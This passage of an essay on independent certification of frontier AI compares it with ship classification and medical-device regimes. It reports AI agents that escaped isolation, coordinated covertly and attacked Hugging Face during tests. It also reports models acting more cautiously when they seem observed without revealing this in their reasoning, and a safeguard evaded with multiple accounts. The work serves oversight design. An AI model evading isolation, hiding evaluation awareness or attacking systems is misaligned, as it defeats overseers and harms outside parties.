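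Software that helps doctors diagnose cancer will normally need assessment by a notified body because the MDR already requires it, but software that ranks job applicants will not, even though it may deprive people of their livelihoods. A system in one of the listed areas can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

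Jacobs and colleagues criticise the rule for products because it makes an AI system's risk category depend on laws written with other dangers in mind. If a product law lets the manufacturer assess a device itself, AI in that device is not high-risk under this rule, however unpredictable the AI is. The AI Act's assessments also do not currently apply to AI in vehicles. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body, which has a professional interest in outside assessment, but the gap they describe follows from the wording of the law.

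The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. They will apply to the listed uses from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

General-purpose models do not fit this system well. A notified body assesses a product for its intended purpose, but people use the same general-purpose model to write letters, find software flaws and plan experiments. The AI Act therefore places these models under the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

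The EU's approach to frontier models is closer to port state control than to its own system for hip implants, because public officials, not the developer, choose the independent evaluator. A notified body can still review a frontier model if a company builds it into a medical device, but it will examine how the device diagnoses or treats patients, not whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

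### Evaluators and the access they depend on

Companies can already buy some kinds of AI certificate. The classification society DNV certifies AI management systems under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This certificate covers how a company organises its work with AI and does not show that a particular model is safe. It resembles a notified body's approval of a manufacturer's quality system without the review of the product. Desai describes a newer service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

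The most demanding evaluations of frontier models depend largely on access that developers grant voluntarily. For example, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on hacking tasks. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

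Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI decided which dates the inquiry covered. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation of the incident or its plans to prevent another one.

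METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run AI models. That is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost. Unlike a fee, the credits could not pay salaries, but METR needed them to get through the records, so OpenAI was supplying both the evidence and the means of analysing it. Stan adds that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR described the AI agents that did much of the analysis as often unreliable.

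OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, although METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

The arrangement had strengths. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to provide more complete records. METR thought the return visits greatly improved the report. The published report also contained serious criticism of OpenAI, even though the investigators depended on the company.

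However, METR acknowledged that it relies on good relationships with developers and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. A classification society may lose a fee if it upsets a shipowner, and an evaluator that takes no fees can still lose the access it needs to do this kind of work.

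METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The FRONTIER Act would give a licensed IVO a legal right of access to the staff, systems and records reasonably necessary for its assessments, but only at the very large developers.

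## Which design features would carry over to AI models

A classification society that annoys one shipowner has thousands of other potential clients, but an evaluator that annoys OpenAI has very few. Suppose one certifier served five frontier developers that each supplied 20% of its revenue, and it would lose all of them if it were exposed as lenient. If being strict with one developer meant losing that client, strictness would pay only if leniency had more than a 20% chance of being exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions usually consider a firm's independence threatened once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees, and they warn that frontier AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that threshold.

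A developer may also update a model within weeks. Updates have sometimes arrived during an evaluation and invalidated the earlier results. Some companies have switched to a weaker version of the model when servers were overloaded, without telling the evaluators.

The tests are less mature too. Assessors use different scenarios and scoring methods, so a pass from one may mean little to another. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the models answered more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to employees of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.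 A model could behave better under observation without anyone at the developer knowing, unlike at PIP, where staff had to hide their silicone from the auditors.

A certificate required only before release can come too late for an AI model, because a developer can use the model internally as soon as it is trained, whereas a tanker can't carry oil until it is built. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, before such a certificate would have been required. Port inspections also have no equivalent for AI. Models run in data centres, and unless the law gives officials a right of entry, they see only the version the public sees. Insurers would also have less evidence to use, since they have centuries of records on shipwrecks, while frontier AI has caused too few large losses to show which safeguards prevent them.

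AI models are easier to certify in some ways. Implants from one factory can vary, but copies of a saved model are identical, so an official can repeat a certifier's test on the same model. The official also has to use the same settings, because small differences in how evaluators run a test can change the result. A government with only five developers to watch could also examine all of them.

### Ten features compared

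| Feature | What it would mean for an AI developer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable licences | Only a certifier with a government licence may assess it | Carries over |
| Assignment and payment through a pool | A public body chooses the certifier and pays it from a levy on developers | Needs change |
| Disclosure of refusals and transfer of open findings | Each new certifier receives the previous one's refusals and unresolved findings | Carries over |
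| Ban on selling consultancy | Its certifier may not help to design its safeguards | Needs change |
| Unannounced access | The certifier can test models and read records without warning | Needs change |
| Public re-checks, published by certifier | Government testers repeat some of the certifier's tests | Needs change |
| Certificates that lapse | A significant change to the model or its safeguards ends the certificate | Needs change |
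| Duty to act on warning signs | The certifier must investigate evidence that something is wrong | Carries over |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Victims can claim a limited sum from the certifier's insurer | Does not carry over |
| Supervisors with their own testers | Government staff test some models themselves | Carries over |

### Choosing and paying the certifier

A revocable licence gives a certifier something to lose. European authorities restricted or suspended several notified bodies after the PIP fraud. Revocable licences would work for AI as well, but a government with only four licensed certifiers would hesitate to close one and lose a quarter of its capacity. The government should therefore be able to withdraw part of a licence, for example by barring a certifier from assessing biological risks while it continues its other work. Deciding who deserves a licence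 is harder. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who assess AI or work on standards and training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk management skills, but disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should accredit assessors.

With a pool, developers couldn't shop for a lenient certifier, and certifiers wouldn't fear losing a client. Neither ships nor medical devices have one, so the best evidence comes from Gujarat, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80% under a package of reforms that included random assignment and central payment. Groves and colleagues call an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses, and "third-party" if it has none. By that definition, most ship surveyors and notified bodies are second-party, while assessors assigned from a pool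 would be third-party.

Two similar proposals already exist. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that leading companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each, into a fund that would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Its fee scheme would be optional, a weakness because the developers with most to hide could stay out. To make good use of scarce expertise, an AI pool should draw lots only among certifiers that understand the developer's technology.

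Even with a pool, a developer gets a new certifier at each rotation. In shipping, an owner must complete overdue repairs before a new society accepts the ship. The same rule would suit a finding that a developer stores its model weights on a poorly secured server. A developer might try to escape other findings by retiring the model and releasing a similar one. Those findings should stay with the developer until a certifier confirms that the new model does not have the same faults. Findings that would show criminals how to misuse a model should go to the next certifier and the government but not to the public.

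The IMO and the EU both bar certifiers from checking their own advice, but a ban for AI would have to cover more than consultancy. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, would bar evaluators from having other significant business with a frontier developer or accepting rewards that depend on their findings. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the association's detailed rules overlook recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

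*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the funders and staff that the association's members share with one another and with the AI industry. These ties are a good reason for disclosure, but they do not show that any particular report was wrong, and METR's criticism of OpenAI suggests that such evaluators are sometimes willing to upset a developer. A ban on ties to developers should cover job offers, shares and free computing as well as fees for advice. It can't exclude everyone who has worked for a developer, because the specialised organisations probably employ only a few hundred people on frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor without such ties.

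### Access and re-checks

PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel only when they knew auditors were coming. An AI developer could similarly use a model with weaker safeguards on days when nobody is testing. Surprise visits would be too rare to catch this, so the certifier needs continuous access to the developer's records and to accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. The industry prefers to keep more control. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of developers, its members may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. That may make sense technically, but it lets the company choose when it is inspected.

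Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. A certifier needs both samples of ordinary use, which show what a model does now, and deliberate tests, which show what it might do in situations that have not yet come up.

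Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed stationing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would learn much more than visiting evaluators do, but the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The early Lloyd's Register had a similar worry and moved its surveyors between ports. Embedded evaluators should likewise move between developers.

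Public re-checks show whether a certifier's work is reliable. Port inspections in Europe have exposed very large differences between classification societies, but the societies' ratings rest on hundreds or thousands of inspections. A certifier that assessed four new models a year would have only 12 certificates after three years, too few to tell carelessness from bad luck. One certificate may rest on hundreds of tests, so government testers could instead repeat individual tests and publish how often their results differed from each certifier's. AI models don't pass through ports where officials can inspect them, so the law would have to require developers to save each certified version and let officials run it.

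### When a model changes or something goes wrong

The principle that a certificate can lapse automatically carries over to AI models, but the five-year cycle of the older systems does not. A missed annual survey automatically suspends a ship's class, and Brundage and colleagues propose that AI certificates lapse in a similar way. Such a certificate would have to name the version of the model, its safety settings and the way the developer offers it. But nobody has agreed on how large a change should end it. If every small adjustment did, developers would spend their time waiting for certifiers, but if only large changes did, a developer could keep the certificate by splitting a large change into small steps. Automatic tests could run after every change and trigger a full review once the model differed too much from the certified version.

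TÜV had to act on evidence against PIP but had no general duty to look for it. An AI law could close that gap by requiring certifiers to read certain records, such as incident reports and records of the developer's use of computing power. Checking computing power resembles comparing PIP's gel purchases with its output of implants. If a developer's chips did twice the work that its declared models needed, the certifier would have to ask what the rest was for. Checking computing power is technically difficult, and less thorough audits will probably have to accept the developer's figures without checking them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a refusal of access against the developer unless it has a good reason.

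Liability is the feature that fits AI worst. The EU's lowest cap for property damage is €2 million, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts such damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. A cap as low as the EU's would hardly affect a certifier's behaviour, but one high enough to change it could bankrupt an organisation like METR, which has between 21 and 50 staff, and an insurer would struggle to price the cover. Modest insurance is still worth having so that victims of ordinary carelessness get some compensation. For disasters, the main incentives to take care would have to be the certifier's fear of losing its licence and the developer's own liability.

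Supervisors need their own testers because an agency that stops doing inspections eventually loses the ability to judge them, as the U.S. Coast Guard found. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, shows that a government can build such a team, though hiring remains difficult. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone with the skills of each role in the development team, because it cannot check work that none of its members understands. The public re-checks would not work without competent government testers either.

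### How much the state should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the best available comparison of auditing across industries. It covers nine systems, eight American and one European, including the approval of aircraft, medical software and radio devices, the audit of company accounts, and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. It rates each industry as high, medium or low on factors such as possible harm to outsiders, uncertainty about the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. It then compares these ratings with how far public bodies developed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

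Public bodies did more of the auditing where the stakes and uncertainty were high and a few companies dominated the market. On a scale from 1 to 3, these factors averaged 2.66 for nuclear cybersecurity and 2.43 for aviation, where public bodies are heavily involved. They averaged 1.43 for radio devices and company accounts, where private firms do most of the auditing. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how concentrated its market becomes.

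Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, run the critical-risk tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review a developer's governance, most of its security and its scores on standard tests. The public bodies would still need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU.

The study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether it works. Medical devices are also a large exception to the pattern. A public agency reviews a hip implant in the United States, while a private notified body reviews the same implant in Europe, so high stakes do not force a state to do the work itself. The better reasons for public testing of AI are practical. The most sensitive tests could reveal how to misuse a model, and there are few enough frontier models for a public team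 to cover.

### Insurers instead of certifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an Institute for Law and AI essay in AI Frontiers, proposes another way to take the choice of assessor away from developers. It recommends compulsory liability insurance instead of independent verification organizations (IVOs) that developers choose and pay, so that the insurer judging the risk has its own money at stake.

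Suppose a developer must have $1 billion of cover, and a new safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected payments would fall from $10 million to $5 million a year, so it would gain by insisting on the safeguard if it costs less than that saving. A certifier on a fixed fee would gain nothing from the reduced risk. The institute (LawAI) adds that one insurer may cover many of the parties that a disaster would hurt. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours without being paid for it, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street captures most of the benefit.

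The argument is convincing for losses that insurers can estimate and afford, but much weaker for catastrophes. If the disaster in the example did $100 billion of damage, the safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, but the insurer would save only $5 million. No one knows, either, whether the yearly chance of the disaster is 1%, which would make the fair premium about $10 million, or 0.01%, which would make it about $100,000. An insurer that guessed too low would win the business, and even if the true chance were 1%, it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim.

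The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A more basic problem, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a way to verify their customers' security.

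Several proposals try to deal with losses too large for a private insurer.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of cover | Private insurance first, then an industry pool, then reinsurance backed by the federal government | Taxpayers carry the worst risks, so developers and insurers worry less about them |
| Public disaster insurance | Developers pay a compulsory fee for each large training run, which depends on the computing power used | If only computing power counts, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one |
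| Catastrophe bonds | Investors receive regular payments but lose their money if a defined disaster happens | Someone must define the disaster in advance, and investors lack data too |
| Shared liability | Each developer pays part of the cost of a rival's disaster, so rivals watch one another | Developers may keep quiet together, since exposure would cost them all |

The first two come from Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, and Trout (2024). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes the bonds, which a government could make a condition of a developer's licence, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues for shared liability. Each would make more money available after a disaster, but someone would still need to examine the models beforehand.

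Supporters of competing private verifiers build on that point. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a market for insuring catastrophic AI risk cannot develop until insurers have a trusted outside source of information, which verifiers would provide. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the non-profit Fathom, stresses that the standard-setter and the tester would be separate, so the verifier could not lower the standard to please a client. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, by another Fathom author in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of the developer's promises.

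Testing has to come before pricing. Separating the standard from the test also helps, if the standard is demanding and covers the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a New York City law on hiring-software audits that seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do. But separating the two leaves open who should pick the verifier. Ship surveyors cannot change the legal limit for corrosion, yet owners can still look for one who measures where the steel is less corroded. Insurers could eventually choose the verifiers, since they would want accurate answers. A public pool could do it sooner because it would not have to wait for insurers to learn how to price the risk.

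### A pool of four certifiers and five developers

Suppose a government has licensed four certifiers to assess five developers. Having so few certifiers is realistic, since Connecticut's pilot allows at most five independent verification organizations, according to AI Frontiers. Every three years, a public clearinghouse assigns certifiers to developers by lot. For each developer, it excludes any certifier that lacks the necessary expertise or has recently exchanged staff with that developer, and it assigns no certifier more than two developers.

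| Developer | Yearly capital spending on AI | Levy at 0.01% | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $10 million | B |
| 2 | $60 billion | $6 million | C |
| 3 | $40 billion | $4 million | A |
| 4 | $30 billion | $3 million | D |
| 5 | $20 billion | $2 million | B |

The levy raises $25 million a year. The clearinghouse pays $4 million for each assessment, regardless of the result or the developer's contribution, and keeps $5 million for re-checks and disputes. At the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggest, the same developers would pay $125 million, enough for much deeper assessments. Certifier C gets its $4 million even if it angers Developer 2. It would also be paid for a careless assessment, so the pool needs the re-checks.

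The public standard requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 10% of a set of hacking tasks. C reports that Developer 2's new model completed 32 out of 400, or 8%. Government testers pick 100 of the tasks at random and run them on the saved copy of the model, which completes 15. If the true rate were 8%, a score of 15 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so the testers ask C for an explanation.

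C replies that it gave the model one attempt at each task, while the testers gave it three. Developer 2 adds that its public service blocks repeated attempts. Brundage and colleagues recommend resolving disputes quickly and independently so that they do not hold up an audit. Here a panel of three has 30 days to decide. C and the government each name one member, and those two choose the chair. Developer 2 must use the extra safeguards until the panel decides, so it gains nothing by delaying.

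The panel pays D to repeat the tests both ways. D gets 8% with one attempt and 16% with three, and finds that a user can avoid the block by opening several accounts. The panel therefore accepts the government's figure. C keeps its licence because its mistake was honest, but it must repeat the assessment at its own expense, and the clearinghouse publishes the correction under C's name. If C had left successful attempts out of its report, the government could have barred it from testing hacking abilities. The finding stays on Developer 2's record and passes to its next certifier unless C first confirms that the safeguards work.

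D may be reluctant to contradict C, because C could be checking D's work the following year and their staff probably know one another. The government's own testers face less of this pressure, which is a reason to have them run the third test if the certifiers begin to agree suspiciously often. Having so few certifiers also limits the government's ability to revoke licences. Each certifier can take at most two developers, so if C lost its licence, the remaining three could still cover all five developers. Two could cover only four, so before revoking a second licence, the government would have to license a replacement or assess the fifth developer itself.
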